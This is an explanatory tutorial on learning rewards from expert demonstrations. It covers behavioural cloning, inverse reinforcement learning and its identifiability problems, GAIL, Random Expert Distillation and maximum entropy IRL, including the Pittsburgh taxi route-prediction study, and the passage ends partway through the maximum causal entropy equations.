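# Learning reward functions from expert demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning, GAIL and Random Expert Distillation compared

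## The setting: expert recordings and no reward

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after every action that measures how well things are going. Somebody has to define that reward. This is easy in chess, where a win can count as +1, but hard in driving, because a good driver weighs speed against comfort, caution and courtesy, and nobody has a formula for the balance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent can exploit a badly chosen reward in ways its designers never wanted. Demonstrating a task is often easier and safer than defining a reward for it.

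Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and Random Expert Distillation (RED) all build a reward from the expert's recordings and then train the agent on that reward. They make different assumptions about the expert and fail in different ways.

### A robot in a corridor

All three methods treat the world as a Markov decision process, or environment for short. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state (the dynamics), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

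Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. The state is the robot's cell. Each action, left or right, moves the robot one cell in that direction, or leaves it in place if a wall blocks it. The robot always starts in cell 2. The true reward, meaning the one the expert pursues, is 1 for every step in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

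A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert's policy, π_E, is to press right every time, even at the dock, where the end wall holds the robot in place. A recording of the expert is a trajectory: cell 2 and right, cell 3 and right, cell 4 and right, then cell 5 and right for as long as the recording runs. The discounted return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps into the run multiplied by γ^t. The expert reaches the dock after three steps, so its return is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + ... = 7.29. A robot that takes two extra steps to reach the dock has a return of 5.90.

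The occupancy measure of a policy is a count of how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

For the corridor expert, the occupancy measure is 1 for (2, right), 0.9 for (3, right), 0.81 for (4, right), 7.29 for (5, right) and 0 for every other pair. Multiplying each entry by its pair's reward and adding up the results gives the return, whatever the rewards are. The occupancy measure therefore contains everything about a policy that affects its return. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build on the related fact that an occupancy measure also determines the policy, at least in the states that the policy reaches, so a learner with the expert's occupancy measure behaves like the expert.

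The support is less detailed than the occupancy measure. It is the set of state-action pairs that the expert's policy can produce, here four out of ten, regardless of how often each occurs. If the expert pressed left in cell 3 once in a thousand visits, the support would include (3, left) just as it includes (3, right), but the occupancy measure would hardly change.

In Ho and Ermon's task, the learner has a fixed set of expert trajectories, cannot ask the expert for more, and gets no reward signal. In the corridor example, it would have a list of cells and moves, with nothing to indicate that the dock matters.

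### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state, using the recorded state-action pairs as training examples. It does not learn a reward or need to act in the environment during training.

The expert never visited cell 1, so the recordings contain no examples of what to do there. If the cloned policy slips once and moves left from cell 2, its next action depends on how it happens to generalise. If that action is left, the robot pushes against the wall forever and loses the entire return because of a single slip. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a slightly misaligned grasp leaves a robot arm with observations unlike any in its training data, leading to more errors. This is usually called compounding error.

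*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on the cloned policy's extra cost. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then the policy's average total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because the policy can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and each mistake can affect up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy makes a mistake in roughly one run out of ten, and a mistake can affect up to 100 steps, so the average extra cost can reach 10. If the policy recovered immediately from every mistake, the average extra cost would be about 0.1.

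This quadratic growth is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that BC with a suitable loss function can often avoid it. Robots pose a further difficulty because motor commands are continuous, so a learner never reproduces them exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system itself damps out disturbances. Their result applies to smooth, deterministic imitators trained by any method that learns from the recordings alone, including IRL without practice. More elaborate policies can avoid this exponential growth, as can BC when the expert data are spread widely enough.

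Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The researcher runs the cloned policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. In the corridor, the researcher would soon ask the expert about cell 1. But DAgger needs an expert who is available during training, which the task here rules out.

How much these problems hurt BC depends on the amount of expert data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Ho and Ermon measured BC scores of 51 from 4 expert trajectories, 1,026 from 11 and 3,384 from 25, compared with the expert's 3,571. On a two-legged robot, BC scored 5,947 from 11 trajectories but only 1,264 from 18. Each score seems to be an average over 50 runs of a single trained policy, so some of that difference is probably luck. On Reacher, a simple two-joint arm, BC did very well and needed less expert data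 than GAIL.

A clone can also fail because the expert acts on information that the policy lacks. A policy as defined above uses only the present state, but Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that human demonstrators inevitably draw on memory and on preferences that no sensor records. In robot-manipulation experiments, they studied why cloned policies do better when they carry out several actions in a row before observing the state again. Compounding error was part of the explanation, but the experts' use of memory usually mattered much more.

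### Learning with practice

IRL, GAIL and RED all let the learner practise in the environment or a simulator of it. The learner acts, observes the resulting states, and adjusts its policy to collect more of the learned reward. This deals with the cell 1 problem, because a robot that ends up in cell 1 can try both actions and discover that right leads back to states with high learned reward, even if no recording shows this.

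Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the expert is pursuing some reward, and searches for one under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than the alternatives. The learner then trains on that reward. Many IRL algorithms are slow because they alternate between adjusting the reward and retraining the policy. The search also has more than one answer, since many rewards fit the same behaviour.

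GAIL trains a policy to match the expert's behaviour directly. It also trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The policy receives reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest attempts, so the reward changes throughout training. If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's pairs from the expert's, and the policy's occupancy measure matches the expert's. GAIL is still in use. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for whole-body robot control, includes it for cases where demonstrations exist, a hand-written reward does not, and the robot need not track the recording frame by frame.

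RED computes its reward once, before practice begins, and then keeps it fixed. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) estimates the support of the expert's policy and gives high reward to state-action pairs on or near it. It trains one neural network to copy another whose weights are random and fixed, using only the expert's pairs as inputs. The copy is accurate on inputs like those and less accurate elsewhere, so its error indicates how far a pair is from what the expert did. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this reward to train a policy.

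Practice takes a lot of interaction with the environment, and outside a simulator it can be dangerous. For the Hopper result from four trajectories, GAIL used about 200 state-action pairs of expert data and 25 million pairs of practice. On the Humanoid robot, it used 75 million pairs of practice. Ho and Ermon estimated that this was roughly as much practice as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

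### Two aims

Learning from demonstrations can have either of two goals. The first is a policy that does what the expert does in the same environment. The second is a reward that stays correct when the environment's dynamics change, so that a new policy trained on it under the new dynamics would still do what the expert would want. Training a new policy in this way is called transfer.

Suppose the corridor robot's two buttons are swapped, so that pressing right moves it left. A cloned policy keeps pressing right and ends up against the wrong wall. Now consider training the robot with one of two rewards. The dock reward gives 1 for every step in cell 5, and the support reward, an idealised form of RED's, gives 1 for every state-action pair in the expert's support. In the original corridor, both produce the same policy of always pressing right, so recordings made there can't be used to tell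 which reward is better. With the buttons swapped, a robot trained on the dock reward learns the new buttons and goes to cell 5. A robot trained on the support reward does best by moving back and forth between cells 2 and 1, collecting 1 each time it presses right in cell 2, and it never reaches the dock.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics it was trained in, and a reward, which can in principle carry over to other dynamics. They add that demonstrations under a single set of dynamics only partly determine the reward, so their method has the expert perform the task under several.

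A method can do well on one aim and offer little on the other. Ho and Ermon question the need to learn a reward when the goal is to act like the expert, and they propose GAIL in response. Wang and colleagues want a policy that scores well on the expert's unknown reward, and they state that they do not aim to match the expert exactly. Neither goal requires a reward that would still work if the environment's dynamics changed.

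### How researchers keep score

Most experiments in this field use a small set of robots simulated in a physics engine called MuJoCo. The benchmark's own reward, given mainly for moving forward, serves as the true reward. Researchers hide it from the learner during training and use it afterwards to score the finished policy. Ho and Ermon report these figures for the robots used most often.

| Robot | Numbers in a state | Numbers in an action | Score of a random policy | Score of the expert |
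|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 3 | 14 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, seen from the side) | 17 | 6 | −282 | 4,463 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 17 | 6 | 0.6 | 6,717 |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | 8 | −70 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 123 | 9,575 |

Because the scales differ so much, papers often rescale scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The BC score of 1,026 on Hopper then becomes 0.28. Raw scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the experts and robot versions differ. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) used a different physics engine and warn against comparing their scores with those from MuJoCo.

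The same robots remain the standard test. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses four of them, with one expert trajectory each. Many experiments also subsample the demonstrations, keeping only every n-th state-action pair of a trajectory, often every twentieth. This makes the task harder, especially for BC, though Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank see little practical reason to throw away recorded data.

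The "expert" is usually another program. Ho and Ermon trained theirs by reinforcement learning on the true reward, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) does the same with a newer algorithm. The standard test of learning without a reward therefore uses tasks where the reward is known. This makes scoring easy, but the expert is unusually tidy because it considers only the current state and pursues the same reward later used to score the learner. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on demonstrations from programs and from people, and found that the best design choices depended on the source. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones.

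The true reward can also help the learner indirectly, when researchers use it to choose settings. Orsini and colleagues compared thousands of settings by their score on the benchmark's reward and dropped the weak ones before the main experiment. Someone who has only recordings cannot choose settings that way, so published scores probably overstate how well these methods would work in the situation they are meant for.

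## Ng and Russell's linear programs: why behaviour does not fix a reward

In the corridor, the dock reward and the support reward produced the same policy, so no recording could show which one the expert was pursuing. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They started with the easiest case, in which there are finitely many states and actions and the learner knows the dynamics. The learner also knows what the expert would do in every state, including states that no recording shows. The reward depends only on the state, and the expert is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher return. Even with this information, many rewards fit the policy, some of them absurd.

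### Which rewards make the expert optimal

A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0

Here R is a list with one reward per state. P_π is a square table whose entry in row s and column s' is the probability that the expert's action in s leads to s'. P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a in every state, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The inequality must hold in every row, so there is one condition per state for each alternative action.

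The inverse matrix equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + ..., which adds up the probabilities of the expert being in each state after 0, 1, 2 and more steps, with later steps discounted. Multiplying it by R gives V, the expert's expected return from each state. The condition then becomes P_πV ≥ P_aV, which means that the average value of the next state is at least as high under the expert's action as under any other. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this from the Bellman optimality condition, under which an optimal policy always takes an action with the highest value. The reward of the current state drops out because the agent collects it whatever it does next.

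A tiny environment makes the condition concrete. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". The expert moves from A to B and then stays in B forever, so

V(B) = R(B)/(1 − γ)

V(A) = R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ)

The alternative in A is to stay there, and the alternative in B is to move back to A. Comparing the policy with either alternative gives the condition V(B) ≥ V(A), and subtracting the two lines above reduces this to R(B) ≥ R(A).

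Rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B satisfy this, but so do −50 and −49. Any constant reward fits too, including zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal. The expert's behaviour shows that B is at least as good as A, but doesn't show the size of any difference.

### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Their remedy was to prefer rewards under which the expert's choices are clearly better than the alternatives. Because every condition is linear in R, a linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, can search for such a reward. It maximises

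Σ_s min_{a ≠ π(s)} (P_π(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_π)^(-1) R − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

while keeping the expert optimal and every reward between −R_max and R_max. P_π(s) and P_a(s) are the rows for state s. The first sum is the margin, the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, added up over all states. The second is a simplicity penalty with weight λ, which pushes rewards to zero unless they add enough to the margin. Without the cap R_max, doubling every reward would double the objective, and the program would have no solution.

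With R_max = 1, the objective in the two-state example is 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). If λ is below 2, the solution is −1 for A and 1 for B. If λ is above 2, it is zero for both. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same collapse to zero in their experiments, and they mention Ng and Russell's approach of choosing a large λ just below the point where this happens. But the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer −1 and 1 to, say, 0.9 and 1. The program's solution is −1 and 1 because of the cap and the preference for a wide margin.

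Ng and Russell tested their method on a 5×5 grid world in which only the upper-right square had a reward. The agent started at the lower left, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Shaz-5 repeated the test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and recovered a reward close to the true one. The test suits the method, though, because the penalty favours rewards with many zeros and the true reward is zero in 24 of the 25 squares.

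Ng and Russell also tested their approach on mountain car, in which a weak engine has to get a car to the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, so there are infinitely many states and the learner can't list a reward for each. They handled such problems by writing the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, so the program only has to find the weights. A third algorithm works from a finite set of trajectories instead of the full policy, which better suits someone who has only recordings.

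### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh proved that, in tasks that never end, adding the same constant to every state's reward or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the dynamics. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a learner can rescale every reward to run from 0 to 1. The zero reward is also consistent with every possible experiment, and the learner can only exclude it by assuming that the expert wants something.

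Reward shaping also preserves the ranking of policies, though less obviously. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for going from state s to state s', where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. Over a whole run, the Φ of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent can't influence. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Ng and colleagues with proving in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

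A shaped reward can look nothing like the original. In the two-state example, let the true reward be 1 for each step in B and 0 in A, with γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| A, move | 0 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 |
| B, move | 1 | −9 |

The expert's return from A is 9 under both rewards. But the true reward is given for being in B, while the shaped reward is given for entering B, with nothing for staying there. Because the shaped reward depends on the action as well as the state, Ng and Russell's programs can't return it, though methods that allow action-dependent rewards can.

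Ambiguity also arises in states where the expert never makes a choice that reveals the reward. The corridor expert never visits cell 1. If the other cells keep their true rewards, cell 1 could have any reward up to 0.81 without making the expert's route from cell 2 suboptimal. With a reward of 0.8 there, a robot that started in cell 1 would do best to stay and never go to the dock. Amin and Singh describe a similar case in a maze, where an expert who takes a shortest path to square x may pass through square y because it likes y, or only because y is on the way.

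For one widely used model of a noisy expert, with fixed dynamics and a fixed starting distribution, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes to state-action pairs that the expert never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this result, which covers continuous states and actions and so applies to robots. Economists who infer preferences from people's choices met the same problem earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result on shaping partly to econometric work from 2002.

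### Watching the expert in more than one environment

An experimenter can learn more by changing the environment and watching the same expert again. Amin and Singh first considered the case where the reward depends only on the state, and the experimenter can give the states any dynamics and sees an optimal expert's full policy each time. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair, as in the example with A and B. A single experiment tests all the pairs and eliminates half of the candidates. The experimenter can find the worst state in the same way.

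The experimenter then measures every other state against these two. In state s, the expert can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability p and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts p until the expert is indifferent between the two options. The reward of s is then 1 − p, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

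Real experimenters have much less control, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only add or remove walls in a 10×10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. When they used a single maze, the largest error in any square was above 5, even with the best maze and λ they tried. With 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible, the error fell to 0.27. With 25 mazes chosen at random, it was 0.97 at best. The expert was optimal, and the learner saw its action in every square.

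Cao and colleagues showed that two environments can be enough if the expert is noisy in a known way. Their expert maximises its return plus a bonus, with weight β, for the randomness of its choices. It takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often, so the frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another. In a single environment, the rewards that fit such an expert are exactly those of the form

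R(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) v(s')

where P(s' | s, a) is the probability of reaching s' and v can be any function of the state. That leaves one free number per state. In the two-state example, the reward has four entries and the policy supplies only two independent numbers, so two remain free.

Observing a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can determine those numbers. For the true and shaped rewards in the table above, ignoring the bonus for randomness, waiting one step in A before moving lowers the expert's return by 0.9 under either reward when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5, waiting lowers the return by 0.5 under the true reward but by 4.5 under the shaped one. A noisy expert with γ = 0.5 would therefore wait in A much more often if it were pursuing the true reward.

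In general, Cao and colleagues proved that two such experts determine the reward up to a constant if their environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning roughly that no shaping in one environment has the same effect as a different shaping in the other. The learner must know both policies, both sets of dynamics, both discount factors and β. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. For n states, the learner builds a matrix with a block of rows for each action a, placing I − γ₁P_a for the first environment next to I − γ₂P_a for the second. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. When only the discount factor differs, it is enough to check that the differences between the actions' transition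 tables, when stacked, have rank n − 1. The two-state example passes this test.

Rolland and colleagues note that under the same condition, a single noisy expert is enough to determine a reward that is known not to depend on the action. AIRL, which builds on GAIL, relies on a similar restriction.

Even when the environments pass the rank test, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward if the two environments are nearly indistinguishable. Some environments fail the test no matter how many experts the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of both the agent and the rest of the state. An expert that can't affect the weather can't reveal through its actions how much it values sunshine. Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker condition under which the learner can still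 train a good policy for a new environment.

### What the remaining ambiguity costs

The ambiguity often does no harm if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for two standard models of a noisy expert, including the one Cao and colleagues used, every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, provided the expert really follows the assumed model. For a perfectly optimal expert, the fitting rewards share the true reward's optimal policies only if the expert uses every optimal action, and even then they may rank other policies differently.

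These guarantees no longer hold when the dynamics change. If an engineer swaps the two buttons in the two-state example, "move" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" takes it to the other state. An agent that learned the shaped rewards in the table now gets 9 each time it presses "move" in A, so it remains there forever, even though the true reward there is 0. This does not contradict the 1999 proof, which concerns a reward that depends on the transition from s to s'. The rewards in the table depend only on the state and the action, so their shaping is correct only for the old dynamics.

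Skalse and Abate proved that any change in the dynamics, even in one state, removes the guarantee. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. After the change, some rewards that fit the expert's behaviour are at distance 1 from each other. The same happens if the discount factor changes, unless actions don't affect the next state.

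A tiny change can do so much damage because shaping terms can be as large as one likes. Suppose Φ(B) is 10,000 instead of 10, and "move" fails once in 100 tries in A but always works in B. The table now gives 9,000 for pressing "move" in A. When the move fails, the agent is still in A and can collect another 9,000, which makes going back and forth between A and B better than staying in B. These worst cases prove that some reward that fits the behaviour fails after a change, but a particular algorithm might not choose that reward.

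How much the ambiguity matters also depends on how the reward will be used. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure the harm for a given use. They consider every reward that fits the data, calculate the largest loss each decision could cause under any of them, and choose the decision whose largest loss is smallest. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another under the true reward. It finds the highest and lowest differences the data allow and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the gap between those two values.

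They tried this on a small simulated road with three lanes, where a fictional person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner had to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left, given one demonstration and five comparisons between trajectories or policies. The true difference was 0.39, but differences from −0.62 to 1.02 were consistent with this information, so the learner could not tell which policy Alice preferred. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fit the information could have given an error of about 1.64.

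Lazzati and Metelli proved that the data and computation Rob-ReL needs grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, tasks of fixed length, rewards between 0 and 1, and a learner that can interact with the environment where the demonstrations took place. It also assumes that some reward satisfies every piece of feedback by some margin. This excludes Ng and Russell's optimal expert, whose return can equal the best possible return but never exceed it. The theorem therefore covers demonstrations only if the learner allows the expert to be somewhat suboptimal.

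Preparing for the worst case can be too cautious when the goal is a policy for a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), by the same two researchers, recommends averaging over the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. The average depends on how likely each reward is assumed to be at the start. The researchers show that the natural choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some expert policies over others before the learner has seen any data. They therefore construct starting assumptions that treat policies evenly, and give a formula for the resulting average reward. Training on this reward makes the agent's policy less arbitrary, but gives the agent no more information about what the expert wants.

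*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another. Whether the players' policies determine the reward again depends on a rank condition. If the condition fails, the bound on the error in the recovered reward may never shrink to zero. The paper looks for a reward under which the responding player would behave approximately as it does under the true one, rather than trying to recover the true reward exactly.

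## Pittsburgh taxi drivers: inverse reinforcement learning with maximum entropy

Ng and Russell assumed that the expert always acts optimally, but people don't always do so. A driver may take the highway on four days out of five and the slower back streets on the fifth. Both choices are optimal only if the reward makes the two routes equally good. A learner can still do as well as this driver without finding the true reward.

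### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. In highway driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. If φ(s) is the list of features and w the list of unknown weights, the reward is w · φ(s), and the expected return of a policy is

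w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)]

The policy's feature expectations, μ(π), list the expected total of each feature the policy collects, with later steps discounted. Two policies with the same μ have the same return, whatever the reward weights are. A learner that matches the expert's μ therefore earns the expert's return without knowing the expert's weights. This is a looser requirement than GAIL's aim of matching the whole occupancy measure.

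The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert an advantage larger than a chosen tolerance. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds and the number of expert trajectories needed grow only slightly faster than the number of features. The final policy is a mixture. At the start of each run, the agent randomly draws one policy from the list and follows it for the whole run. The probability of drawing each policy is set so that the average features are close to the expert's.

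They tested this in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm found policies that visibly copied every style, though a person picked the best from those it produced. The weight on collisions was 0.234 for the nasty style and −0.077 for the nice one. These weights make sense, but the theory guarantees only the policy's return, not the weights.

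Both the weights and the policy remain ambiguous. Suppose the highway takes 10 minutes, the back streets take 15, and travel time is the only feature. A driver who takes the highway 80% of the time averages 11 minutes. With any negative weight on minutes, the optimal policy is to always take the highway, which averages 10 minutes. With any positive weight, it is to always take the back streets, which averages 15. A mixture of the two policies can match the driver's 11 minutes, but so could always taking a third route, if there were one that took 11 minutes. Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing between policies that match.

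### Turning rewards into probabilities

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied such a rule. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one. It favours some trajectories over others only as far as the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, as turns at an intersection do, this distribution is

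P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(τ) is the sum of the features along trajectory τ, and θ is the list of weights, so θ · f(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. The normalising constant Z(θ), the sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.72 times as likely.

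For the driver with two routes, Z cancels out when one probability is divided by the other:

0.8 / 0.2 = 4 = exp(R_highway − R_back streets)

The difference in reward is log 4, or about 1.39. Since the highway saves 5 minutes, each minute of driving lowers the reward by about 0.28. The model can now predict choices that nobody has recorded. For example, if a third route took 20 minutes, it predicts that the driver would take the three routes 76%, 19% and 5% of the time.

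The driver's mistakes also determine the scale of the reward, which an optimal expert's behaviour never does. Doubling all the rewards would mean that the driver took the highway 16 times as often as the back streets, instead of 4 times. But the scale is relative to the driver's randomness, so someone who cares twice as much about time and is also twice as erratic would drive exactly the same way.

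The learner finds θ by maximising the likelihood of the recorded trajectories. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, has a simple form:

expert's average features − expected features under the current weights

At θ = 0, the model predicts that the driver takes each route half the time, for an average of 12.5 minutes. The expert's average is 11, so the gradient is 11 − 12.5 = −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, θ becomes −0.15. The model now gives the highway a probability of 68% and predicts an average of 11.6 minutes, so the next gradient is −0.6. The updates shrink until θ reaches −0.28 and both averages are 11. The features then match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the return applies. When outcomes are certain, the search can't get stuck because the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum.

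### Two passes over the road map

The number of possible routes through a city grows exponentially with their length, so a computer can't list them all to find the expected features. Ziebart and colleagues compute these features with two passes over the map instead.

The backward pass starts by giving the destination a value of 1. For each turn a driver could make from a road segment, it multiplies the exponential of the segment's reward by the value of the next segment. It then adds these products to get the segment's own value. After enough rounds of these updates, a segment's value equals the normalising constant for a trip that starts there. The probability of a turn is its product divided by the segment's value.

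The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 on the first segment of the trip and spreads it over the map according to the turn probabilities. Adding up each segment's probability over time gives its expected number of visits. Multiplying each segment's features by its expected visits and summing over all segments gives the expected features.

Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road before splitting. If all rewards are zero, the point where those two split has a value of 2, because two routes lead on from there. A driver at A takes the shared road with probability 2/3, and each complete route has probability 1/3. An earlier kind of model, which bases each turn only on the best route that follows it, would give the two roads out of A equal probability, so the separate route would get 50% and the other two 25% each. A drawback of counting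 whole routes is that two routes that differ by a single side street still count as two.

### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They represented the Pittsburgh area's roads with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. After fitting the GPS points to the roads, they had about 13,000 trips. They dropped roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and the other 7,403 trips for testing.

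The researchers described each route with 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. They learned one set of weights for all drivers and destinations. To save time, they considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes for each trip.

Given the start and destination of a test trip, each model had to predict the route. The simplest baseline picked the fastest route according to road speeds and learned nothing from the drivers. Maximum margin planning looks for a reward that makes the recorded routes clearly better than all others. The action-based model chooses turn by turn, and the researchers tested both its most probable route and the route with the highest total reward under its learned reward function.

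| Model | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model was best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. Most of the gain over the fastest route came simply from learning from the drivers, since the action-based model also achieved much of it. The maximum entropy model's advantage over the action-based model was clearer in the probabilities, as it gave the driver's actual route nearly three times the probability on a typical test trip.

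The model can also predict where a cab is going. For each possible destination, it compares the routes that remain open with those that were available at the start. A cab heading west would be wasting time if its destination were in the east, so eastern destinations become less likely. A companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), also predicted the driver's decision at the next intersection.

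All of these tests measure predictions. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so the study could not check whether the learned weights were right.

### When luck plays a part

The formula for P(τ) needs a correction when an action can have several outcomes. The 2008 paper multiplied each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its random outcomes, and assumed that this randomness had little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where this method fails badly. An agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half.

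The shortcut's average reward is −49.5, so a sensible agent would almost never take it. Yet without discounting, the 2008 formula gives the safe path a weight of e, the lucky shortcut a weight of e/2, and the unlucky shortcut almost no weight. The model therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut one time in three, as if the agent could choose to be lucky for a small penalty.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by measuring only the randomness of the agent's actions, each given what the agent knows at the time. With discounting, the solution is

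Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

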